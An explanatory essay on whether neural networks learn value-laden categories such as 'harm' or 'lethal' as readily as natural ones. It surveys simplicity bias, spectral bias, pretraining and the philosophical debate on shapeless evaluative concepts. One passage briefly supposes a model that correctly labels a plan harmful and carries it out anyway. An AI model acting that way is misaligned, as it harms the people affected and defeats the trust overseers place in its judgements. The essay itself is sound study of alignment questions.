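# Do neural networks learn value-laden categories as readily as natural ones?

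## What makes a category natural or value-laden?

A category such as "tree", "poison", "harm" or "important side effect" divides cases into those that belong and those that do not. Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, learn categories from examples instead of written definitions, then apply them to new cases. Anyone who wants AI systems to respect human values has reason to ask whether a network applies "harm" to new cases as people would, and as reliably as it applies "tree". It might not, because what counts as a tree depends on similarities among plants, while what counts as harm depends partly on what people care about.

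### Two poisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the difference between natural and value-laden categories in 2008 with two imaginary poisons. One makes a kidney wither away. People call it dangerous but not fatal, since a person can live on one kidney. The other kills nearly every neuron in the brain but spares enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing, as long as a hospital supplies nutrition. Yudkowsky supposes that most people would call this one fatal. Both poisons ruin an organ and leave the body breathing, but people classify them differently because they care far more about the brain than about a kidney. The word "fatal" groups outcomes by how bad they are, which makes it useful for choosing between them.

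The brain poison does make a difference to prediction, since the patient will never speak or recognise a relative again. But losing a kidney also has predictable consequences, for instance for what a second injury would do, and a physiologist could define a useful category based on those. Many different categories would be useful for prediction here, and that usefulness gives no reason to reserve the word "lethal" for one of them.

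The verdict on the brain poison is also less settled than the example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains that a patient whose higher brain has stopped working but whose brainstem still drives breathing is alive under the whole-brain standard. The rival higher-brain approach counts the same patient as dead, because it equates death with the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness. Many philosophers and bioethicists favour this approach, but no country has written it into law. Part of the dispute is metaphysical (is a human being an organism or a mind?), so differences in what people care about may not explain all of it. But some of those who see dying as a gradual process hold that somebody has to choose the point that counts as death, and that values should guide the choice. If they are right, a learner that knew every physiological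 fact about the patient could not place the boundary from those facts alone.

### The two definitions

Someone who is told that the animal behind a door is a dog can predict that it has four legs and sharp teeth, and that it probably barks. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, attributes the usefulness of categories like "water", "dog" and "hurricane" to the clusters of properties that go with them. "Round and green things" has no such cluster, because it includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have little else in common.

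A natural category has a boundary that follows structure in the world, so drawing it helps predict unseen properties. A value-laden category has a boundary that nobody can draw reliably without information about what people care about. "Important side effect" is a clear example. Suppose a cancer drug raises a thyroid hormone by 5 percent and the brain chemical serotonin by 5 percent. If the extra serotonin changes the patient's emotional life and the extra hormone has no noticeable effect, people will call only the serotonin change important, a distinction they could not draw from blood chemistry alone.

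Some categories fit neither definition, and others fit both. "Round and green" is neither natural nor value-laden, because it predicts nothing further about an object and anyone who can see can apply it without knowing what people want. *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (Alexandrova, 2018) examines scientific variables whose definitions presuppose a value judgement, including health, unemployment and well-being. For example, before psychologists can report that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being, they must decide what well-being is. The field has three main candidates: a favourable balance of good feelings over bad, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning. The psychologists' finding is still a statistical regularity, so well-being is natural as well as value-laden.

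The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought we could separate appraising from estimating. Appraising something means endorsing an ideal and judging the thing by it, while estimating means only judging how far the thing has the features the ideal calls for. Alexandrova argues that scientists should not try to eliminate appraisal from science. Peters disagrees, and denies that science would lose any knowledge by restating findings that rest on appraisals in conditional form ("if well-being is life satisfaction, then..."). The distinction is useful for a learning system whichever of them is right. The information about values lies in the choice of standard, and once someone has made that choice, much of the remaining work is ordinary prediction.

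### A matter of degree

Human interests influence nearly every category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example of a natural grouping and "culinary vegetables" as an example of one that reflects what cooks want, though it isn't arbitrary. Many classifications fall between these two and cut across one another. The philosopher John Dupré points out that people ordinarily count calla lilies as lilies while botanists exclude them from the lily genus, and he regards both groupings as legitimate. Conventionalists go further and deny that any classification is naturally privileged, even the chemist's over the cook's. But Khalidi notes that even the sceptics grant that some categories are more useful for thinking than others, and the definition of a natural category used here requires little more than that.

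Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, uses the old puzzle of whether dolphins are fish to show that our interests determine which features we compare, but the facts determine which things are similar in those features. Davis treats each animal as a point, with one coordinate for each feature. Dolphins are close to fish on fins and body shape but close to mammals on other features, so anyone who reasoned that dolphins probably lay eggs because 97 percent of known fish species do would be wrong. In a numerical example, the point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) is very near (1, 2, 2, 1) on the first two coordinates and very near (8, 9, 9, 10) on the last two. Ancient sailors had reason to look at different features than modern biologists do.

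Redrawing a category's boundary to suit a wish makes the category less informative, and Davis calculates the loss for job titles. Suppose two thirds of jobs have low pay and a humble title, and one third have high pay and a grand one. Pay can then be inferred from the title with certainty, so the title provides about 0.918 bits of information about pay. If employers then give a grand title to half of the low-paid staff to please them, it provides only about 0.25 bits.

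"Poison" falls somewhere between a natural category and a value-laden one. Chemistry alone gives no particular reason to group cyanide with hemlock, and the theobromine in chocolate, harmless to people at ordinary doses, can kill a dog. An interest in human health makes a dose's effect on the human body the relevant feature. Experiments can then settle nearly all cases, and values matter only in borderline ones, such as vodka. "Lethal" has more of these borderline cases, and with "harm" or "true happiness", people rely on their values in almost every hard case. We could roughly measure how value-laden a category is by how much information about human concerns a learner still needs after somebody has chosen the features. Some writers on AI safety argue that this amount is large, but that is a separate dispute.

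### How a network learns a category

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Each layer transforms the data it receives, and the last layer produces an answer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody specifies by hand which features the network should detect. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The internal features a trained network uses to encode its inputs are called its representation of them.

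Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in stages, starting with a long one called pretraining. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software converts large amounts of text into tokens, which are short chunks such as common words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict what is likely to come next. Pretraining doesn't require anyone to label anything as kind or harmful, although people often do so in the text itself.

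Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand conversations in which an assistant answers well. It changes the model's weights again. A user can also include worked examples in the text given to the model with a question. These in-context examples don't change the weights, and they affect only the answers the model gives while that text is in its input.

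### Why examples never fix the boundary

Any amount of training covers a finite number of cases, and many different rules will agree on all of them. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) counts the possible rules in an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner has to work out which days are good for tennis. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the air is warm or cold, the humidity is normal or high, and the wind is strong or weak, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible kinds of day. Any set of these might be the good ones, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible rules.

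The learner now sees three days. Two were sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak wind, and both were good for tennis. The third was rainy, cold and humid with strong wind, and it was bad for tennis. Each example halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves 2,097,152. Exactly half of these rules classify any given one of the 21 unseen days as good, so a learner that gave every rule equal weight would rate good and bad as equally likely for each of those days.

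Suppose instead that the learner considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require one particular value or accept any. There are 109 such rules, including the one that rejects every day, and only six are consistent with the same three examples. All six reject a cloudy, cold day, although the learner never saw one. The learner can reach this conclusion only because its rules were restricted, and the restriction did not come from the examples. The restriction also prevents the learner from representing the rule "sunny or warm", even if that rule is correct.

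Such a restriction is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its training examples equally well. The need for an inductive bias grows quickly with the number of attributes. Forty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a trillion cases, and the number of possible rules is two raised to the power of the number of cases. Yudkowsky compares the number of rules that a learner excludes in advance with the number that evidence excludes, and concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

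A learner that treats a new day like the most similar day on record still needs a bias, because it must choose which features count before it can compare days. If belonging to any possible set of days counted as a feature, any two different days would share exactly as many features as any other two, so no day on record would resemble the new one more than another. Davis found that human interests influence this choice of features.

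A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, the procedure that adjusts its weights and, in fine-tuning, the representations left by pretraining, rather than from an explicit list of permitted rules. Suppose a network learns the value-laden category "lethal" from thousands of poisonings in which every victim either woke up again or stopped breathing for good. The rules "the victim stops breathing" and "the victim never wakes" both fit every example, but only one classifies the brain poison as lethal. The network's bias determines how it classifies that poison.

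### Three meanings of "knowing what harm is"

People who ask whether a network knows what harm is may mean any of three things. One is whether it can predict human verdicts, for instance that most people call the brain poison lethal. We can test this by comparing its predictions on new cases with a sample of human answers.

Or they may be asking whether the network has a compact internal representation of the category. Its correct answers could come from one feature that is active for every sort of harm, or from separate associations for things such as bleeding, insults and fraud. Finding out requires examining the network's representations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

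A model may correctly label a plan as harmful and carry it out anyway, so accurate labeling doesn't show that the category guides what the model does. Only observing its behavior can show that, preferably in situations where nobody has asked it for a moral opinion.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An anthropologist can predict a community's verdicts without sharing any of its values, and a good torturer needs to understand very well what hurts. Conversely, a system might avoid harm quite reliably through many narrow habits, with no compact category behind them. Askell and Carlsmith draw a related distinction in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have. They attribute most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.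 A perfect score on a quiz of moral verdicts would be evidence against limited knowledge alone, and only for the kinds of case in the quiz.

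## Which functions do neural networks learn readily?

When many functions fit the training examples, a neural network usually learns one of the simpler ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. This bias matters for value-laden categories because a network should need more examples to learn a complicated boundary than a simple one, and should make more mistakes on cases the examples don't settle. But researchers measure simplicity in several ways, and a function that is simple for one network can be complex for another.

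### Networks with random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a problem small enough to analyse in detail. Their network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs make 2⁷ = 128 possible cases, which correspond to the 24 kinds of day in the tennis example. A function gives an answer for each case, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

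The parameter–function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes, and many settings compute the same one. If the map assigned the same number of settings to every function, random weights would produce any given function with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and nobody could expect to see the same function twice. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers and found that individual simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The network had not seen any examples, so training can't have caused this bias toward simple functions.

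An approximate upper bound describes the pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is the number of bits it takes to describe f. Ideally, K(f) would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function, but no algorithm can calculate that for every function. Mingard and colleagues instead write the function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and measure how well a standard compression method, Lempel–Ziv, shortens it. "Always no" gives 128 zeros and compresses to almost nothing, while a list of coin tosses hardly compresses. The constants a and b depend on the network, not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the function's maximum probability.

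The bias has to be this steep to make a difference because the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. A learner without a bias would therefore nearly always pick a complex one. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel. Mingard and colleagues found that random draws from a network with ordinary starting weights were about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. Such a network can still reach a complex function if the examples require one, but the large number of complex functions doesn't make simple ones improbable.

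### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias helps with learning by varying it through the activation function, the fixed formula that each neuron applies to its total input before passing the result on. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the bias hardly changes however widely the starting weights vary. The tanh function squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1, and with it a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. They compared a tanh network with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, which is about as biased as a ReLU network, with one with a spread of 8. Even at 8, the network's simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function.

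Both networks were trained on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the new cases, as in the tennis example. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors on the new cases than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over 1,000 training runs for each target, the strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased network a more complex one.

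A wider spread of starting weights could affect training in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the bias made the difference. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be, using only the random-weight probabilities and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. These predictions captured the main trends. They saw a similar decline in performance on handwritten digits and small photographs, although those problems are too large for the full calculation. Their methods don't cover everything that matters in large models, and they expect that much recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

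### What a network learns first

Another way to study the bias is to watch a network during training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues (2018) added together ten waves, from slow to fast, and trained a network to reproduce the resulting curve. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. This tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones is called spectral bias. A function has a low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes, and a high frequency if small changes in the input make the output repeatedly rise and fall. Rahaman and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves need many weights tuned precisely to work together.

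Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, state the idea formally. After ℓ steps of training, the gap between the network's function and the best fit to the data is a sum of basic patterns:

f_ℓ − f* = Σ α_i(ℓ) φ_i

Here f_ℓ is the network's current function, f* is the best fit, φ_i is a pattern such as a wave, and α_i(ℓ) is how much of that pattern the network still has wrong. Spectral bias means that α_i shrinks faster for lower-frequency patterns. The overview *Spectral methods* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which relies on an approximation to training called the neural tangent kernel. In this approximation, each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that determines how quickly its error shrinks. If each step removes half of the error in one pattern and 1 percent of the error in another, then after ten steps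 about 0.1 percent of the first error remains and about 90 percent of the second. For some architectures, the low-frequency patterns have the large eigenvalues, which explains spectral bias in those cases but not in every network.

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) also found this bias in modern image classifiers. On a standard set of small photographs, changes to training that raised accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the classifiers learned higher-frequency functions for classes whose members varied more. "Harm" is also a varied class, but we can't infer from a study of photographs what frequency it would need.

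In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023) looked for the labels that a network learns most easily by training a second network to invent them. The second network was trained to choose labels so that the learner, after training on about 30 labelled points, could predict the remaining labels well. Giving every point the same label would have made this trivial, so they required the labels to cover a range of values. The easiest labellings again had low frequencies, including for a network that communicates in spikes, as brain cells do.

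Other researchers have looked at which statistics of the data a network uses, rather than the frequency of the function it learns. The simplest statistic is the mean, such as the average colour of each pixel in pictures of ships. Next is the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the other class. They also performed well at that stage on artificial images that shared only low-order statistics with the training images, but lost this ability later.

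Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, trace how this order arises in a perceptron, a very simple network. Its decision boundary depends first on the mean of each class, then on means and covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. The later steps can take a long time. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) reports that two-layer networks trained to separate artificial data with planted differences of all three kinds learned the differences in the same order, with long periods in between when their test error didn't improve.

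Many value-laden categories depend on combinations of facts. A false statement is a lie if the speaker knows it is false and means the listener to believe it. Otherwise it may be a mistake, a joke or a line in a play. No single feature reliably separates lies from these other false statements. If the same order of learning holds for a network that works from such features, it would learn rough tendencies first, such as "lies contain false statements". It would learn the combination later, and only if the training examples required it to tell lies from other false statements.

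### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, a small reduction of every weight after each update. It improves performance on new cases almost universally, and researchers have had little idea why. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a theorem that connects small weights to short descriptions. It applies to looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly with a growing memory and can therefore carry out any computation that a computer can. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and stay below a fixed maximum. For such networks,

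min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here θ stands for the weights of a network that computes f, and the minimum is over all such networks. ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. K(f) is now the true Kolmogorov complexity, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof first shows that a network with a small sum has a short description. Each nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to the sum, so such a network has few nonzero weights. If there are n of them, a program can describe the network by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight, plus a little more for each value. To prove the converse, Musat builds a network that stores any given program in the pattern of which weights are zero, and then runs it. This pattern also holds about log₂ n bits per nonzero weight,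 so the two estimates match. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible solution to the training problem is therefore close to the shortest description of the data. But the theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution, and it doesn't extend to random weights. Musat shows that as looped networks get larger, drawing their weights independently gives either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never produce any output. Mingard and colleagues' bound and Musat's theorem both link networks to K(f), but they concern different kinds of network, and neither implies the other.

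### The bias depends on the design

Not all neural networks favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks of many designs random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, compressibility and a related measure based on polynomials, which all agreed closely. ReLU-like activation functions, residual connections (which let a signal bypass a layer) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) lower complexity. Greater depth, larger weights and multiplication between internal signals raise it, although depth and large weights make little difference in ReLU networks. Adding more neurons to a layer has no effect.

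Teney and colleagues built a network without the bias by giving all frequencies equal weight. With random weights, its functions look like white noise, and although training can adjust it like any other network, it is practically useless. They also tested a task that suits complex functions. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and has to decide whether their sum leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. As the sum rises, the right answer alternates between yes and no, more often for smaller M. An ordinary ReLU network learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fit the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers had adjusted them to favour more complex functions. Others failed even after adjustment, so matching the level of complexity isn't enough.

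The untrained language model GPT-2 follows the same pattern. With random weights and its usual components, it produces fairly repetitive sequences of tokens, and replacing its activation function with tanh or a sine wave makes the sequences more complex. This suggests that language models get at least part of their simplicity bias from the same components as smaller networks.

In later work, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, had a computer search for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, the search arrived at something very close to the functions already in common use. For other tasks it found functions that favour more complex solutions and perform better:

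| Task | Standard ReLU networks | Networks with learned activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Near the best result | Almost no improvement |
| Giving the class of the same images as a number | Lower accuracy | Clear improvement |
| Classifying rows of a table (16 datasets) | Generally worse than decision trees | About level with decision trees |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition | 19.9 percent average accuracy | 61.5 percent with one function for all tasks |

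Teney and colleagues attribute the results for tables to how abruptly the right answer can change. Two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing, but a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, may call for a different answer. Moral verdicts can also depend on one detail. An operation that is medical treatment when the patient agrees to it may be an assault when the patient refuses. Researchers chose today's standard components by trial and error, largely on image tasks, so the components' success with photographs gives limited reason to expect equal success with categories that can depend on one detail. However, Teney and colleagues used small networks for these tests, and a large language model reads about the patient's consent in text instead of receiving it as one cell in a table.

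The best strength of simplicity bias varies even within image classification. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP models, which OpenAI pretrained to match images with text. They measured the bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to the coarse, gradually changing parts of an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. A stronger bias went with better performance out of distribution (on cases that differ in kind from the training examples), while a weaker bias went with better resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes made to an image to cause an error). The bias can also lead a network to learn an easy surface feature instead of the intended category.

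### Is simplicity an explanation?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, doubt that simplicity bias explains why networks succeed on new cases. They contrast it with an older explanation from statistical learning theory, which depends on the capacity of the whole class of functions that a learner can choose from. Capacity measures, roughly, how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low and there are enough examples, a theorem guarantees that the error on the training examples is probably close to the error on new cases from the same source. The guarantee holds even for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. Conversely, the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity, although α is its only adjustable number.

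This theorem doesn't help with modern networks, because their capacity is far too high. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit photographs with randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The newer explanation is that training produces a simple function from among all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with success on new cases, and think such a theorem is unlikely, because a function's description length depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, calling the network's bias "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good reasoning.

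An example from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows how hard it is to do without such an assumption. An unknown function turns whole numbers from 0 to 18 into whole numbers in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 stays 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits all three examples, and it turns 0 into 9. The obvious guess belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀, and the cubic belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, so their capacity gives no reason to prefer the obvious guess.

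Musat derives an error bound for looped networks. If such a network gets all n training examples right, its chance of error on a new one is, with high probability, below a figure close to its description length divided by n. As Sterkenburg and colleagues argue about earlier bounds of a similar type, this is informative only if a network with a short description happens to fit the data, and whether one does depends on the problem. The bound therefore does not supply the missing theorem, though it may appear to. It also covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, so it would not apply to the brain poison if the network had been trained on ordinary poisonings.

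The critique doesn't undermine the experiments. Mingard and colleagues didn't need a general theorem to observe that weakening the bias hurts performance on simple targets. They also accept that no learner does better than another on average over all possible targets, and they attribute the success of networks to the bias together with structure in the data. The assumption that real problems have the right structure still needs support. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three defenses of it. The world as a whole may be simple, though they find such a general claim hard to believe. People may collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or researchers could argue for the assumption one domain at a time, as Batterman and Woodward do for photographs.

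The differences that Teney and colleagues found between tasks favour the last approach. On that approach, success with trees and ships doesn't by itself show that networks learn "harm" easily, so anyone who claims they do needs evidence about human judgements of harm. People do make and label the data from which a network learns about harm, so the idea that our own practices put simple patterns into data may be more plausible for harm than for trees.

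### Biases from earlier training

A network can also acquire new biases from what it learns. Young children tend to assume that objects with the same name have the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) investigated how much experience a network needs to develop this bias. Their simplest network received each object as 60 binary digits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. They trained it to give objects names that depended only on shape.

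Feinman and Lake tested the network with a new object and three others, one matching its shape, one its colour and one its texture. All the shapes, colours and textures were new to the network. They counted as the network's choice whichever of the three it represented internally as most similar to the new object. Before training, the network chose the shape match 35 percent of the time, the colour match 33 percent and the texture match 32 percent. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it chose the shape match 80 percent of the time. It had learned that shape matters for names, and it applied this to shapes it had never encountered.

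A convolutional network, a type designed for images, needed somewhat more examples to learn from pictures. It reached 75 percent with six examples of each of eight categories. When the names depended on colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias, and needed less data to do so. The training data thus determined which preference the networks acquired, but some preferences were easier to acquire than others. The objects were artificial and the naming rule was perfectly consistent, whereas children's ordinary experience is much less consistent.

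Dorrell and colleagues analyse a simplified case that helps explain how earlier learning can have this effect. In this case, the early layers of a network stay fixed and only the last layer learns. The fixed layers turn each input into a set of features, which determine which patterns have large eigenvalues. The last layer needs fewer examples to learn those patterns than to learn others. Replacing random early layers with layers that have already learned to detect shape will therefore make distinctions of shape easier to learn, even though the new task is unchanged.

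Pretraining should have a similar effect on a much larger scale. A pretrained language model already has features for many of the distinctions that help to predict text. Fine-tuning can build a new category from them, so a boundary that would be very complicated in raw tokens might need only a small adjustment. The simplified case is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning usually changes more than the last layer. It also doesn't establish which features the model has. If pretraining gave the model a feature for polite wording but no usable one for harm, and the fine-tuning examples fit both, the model would be more likely to learn politeness.

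Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of past problems is logically compatible with every possible next problem, so a learner with past experience still needs a starting bias to decide what that experience implies about new tasks. In Feinman and Lake's simplest network, part of that bias came from the layout of the inputs. New shapes arrived through the same 20 inputs as the old ones, so weights that had become sensitive to shape applied to the new ones too.

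### Simple for which network?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any set of preferences among functions counts as a simplicity bias in some language, because we can always construct a code that gives short names to the functions to which a learner assigns high probability. They suggest asking how accessible a function is to a learner, given the information it already has, rather than how simple the function is. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it for a reader who has memorised the play. A rule that refers to human concerns could be long for an untrained network and short for one that has learned to represent those concerns.

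Even the experiments depend on a choice of language for describing the inputs. Mingard and colleagues list the 128 cases in a particular order before compressing the answers, and shuffling the list could make a simple function look complex. They report similar results with other measures of complexity, so their conclusions don't rest on that one choice, but those measures also take the seven inputs as given. Feinman and Lake found that when they laid textures directly over the colours in their pictures, the convolutional network showed a shape bias before any training, so they moved texture into a separate channel of the image.

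The two rules for "lethal" raise the same difficulty. A network that receives only a record of the victim's breathing can express "the victim stops breathing" as a short rule, but it cannot express "the victim never wakes" at all. For a network that already has a feature for consciousness, both rules may be equally short. The description length of "lethal" for a particular pretrained model depends on the features that model has learned, so no theorem about networks in general can supply it.

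## Is there a short rule behind a value-laden category?

A network biased toward simple functions will learn "important side effect" easily only if some function that is simple for that network correctly separates important side effects from unimportant ones. Several writers on AI safety have argued that no such function exists. The cancer drug that raises a thyroid hormone and serotonin by 5 percent each can illustrate the steps of their argument.

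### Why the boundary might be complicated

In this argument, a change in the patient's body is important if it makes things better or worse by the standards of the people concerned. Only the extra serotonin is important by that test, because the patient minds the change in mood it causes.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. A perfect biochemist could predict every consequence of both changes and still have no reason to rank one above the other. A creature that valued a steady thyroid level and didn't care about its own moods would rank the two changes in the opposite order from ours without making any factual mistake.

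If the facts don't supply the standard, a learner has to get it from somewhere else, and it matters how much there is to learn. The argument's defenders make the empirical claim that human standards consist of many separate concerns, such as pain, mood, memory, dignity and fertility, and that no short formula generates them all. If they are right, someone who could describe the world only in biochemical terms would need a very long message to say which changes are important.

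Given a limited set of examples, a learner with a simplicity bias will choose a shorter rule than the intended one if one fits the examples, and will make mistakes wherever the two rules give different answers. Suppose programmers teach a system the category "person" from living people and ordinary objects, and it later encounters the brain of someone who was frozen at death in the hope of revival. By most physical measures, the frozen brain is more like a rock than like any of the people in the examples. Many people would still want the system to be careful with it because the person might be revived, a consideration that made no difference to any case in the training set.

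The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim. The rule "whatever would noticeably change how the patient feels or functions" is ten words long and classifies both chemicals correctly. But it is short only for a reader who already understands feeling and functioning, and the vocabulary of biochemistry has no terms for either.

### "Any impact" and "bad impact"

A broad category can take fewer bits to specify than a narrower one inside it. A library of every possible book contains less information than a library with a single book, because the words "every possible book" completely specify the first, while specifying the second requires writing out the book.

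The same holds for side effects. Suppose a monitoring system tracks 1,000 quantities in a patient's body, and a 5 percent change matters for 50 of them. A rule that flags a 5 percent change in any quantity is short. To flag only the changes that matter, the rule must also specify the 50. If they have nothing simple in common, that takes about 282 bits, because there are roughly 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 items from 1,000. Specifying "bad impact" takes more bits still, since a rise in one quantity may be welcome and a fall harmful, and some changes matter only in combination.

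Defenders of the complexity argument therefore suggest that engineers could tell a system to keep all side effects small and show a person any that remain, instead of teaching it which side effects are bad. The person then supplies the missing information case by case. This produces many false alarms, since a drug that cures cancer, for example, changes a great deal about the body for the better.

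"Any impact" also needs more human input than it appears to, because somebody has to choose a sensible scale for every quantity. Body temperature is about 37 degrees Celsius, or 310 kelvin. A 5 percent rise on the Celsius scale is a fever. A 4 percent rise on the kelvin scale, which the rule would ignore, is a rise of 12 degrees and would kill the patient. One general instruction, such as to measure each change against the quantity's normal range of variation, might cover most quantities, and that instruction is still far shorter than a list of human concerns.

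### Categories without a shape

Philosophers have long argued about whether evaluative words follow a describable pattern. Much of the dispute concerns "thick" terms, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an example. Someone who calls an act selfish usually means that it was bad in some respect, but also implies that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. "Bad" is thin by comparison, because calling an act bad reveals almost nothing else about the act.

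John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things an evaluative term applies to may share nothing that anyone could describe without evaluative language. He accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some descriptive respect, which philosophers call supervenience. But supervenience doesn't guarantee that all cruel acts share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty include kicking a dog, making fun of someone sensitive, and leaving a person off the guest list for a party. A spinal tap is painful but not cruel, and Little thinks we can't explain the difference without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Blackburn called this supposed lack of a common pattern "shapelessness".

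A shapeless category, one with no descriptive pattern at all, would be worse for a learner than a merely complex one. Its shortest description in neutral terms would be hardly shorter than a list of its members. A learner with access only to neutral features could memorise the examples but would learn nothing from them about new cases.

### The reply that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000, in a paper since reissued as *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024). It describes someone whose moral judgment of an act changes only in response to new descriptive information. This person hears that an agent broke a promise and judges the act wrong, then decides it was right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life. On learning that many more people died as a result, the person returns to the original verdict.

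Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the argument that Jackson, Pettit and Smith build on this dependence. People learn "wrong" from finitely many examples, yet they apply the word consistently to new cases. According to the three philosophers, the best explanation is that people have picked up on something the wrong acts share. If the acts shared no pattern at the descriptive level, consistent use of the word would be incredible.

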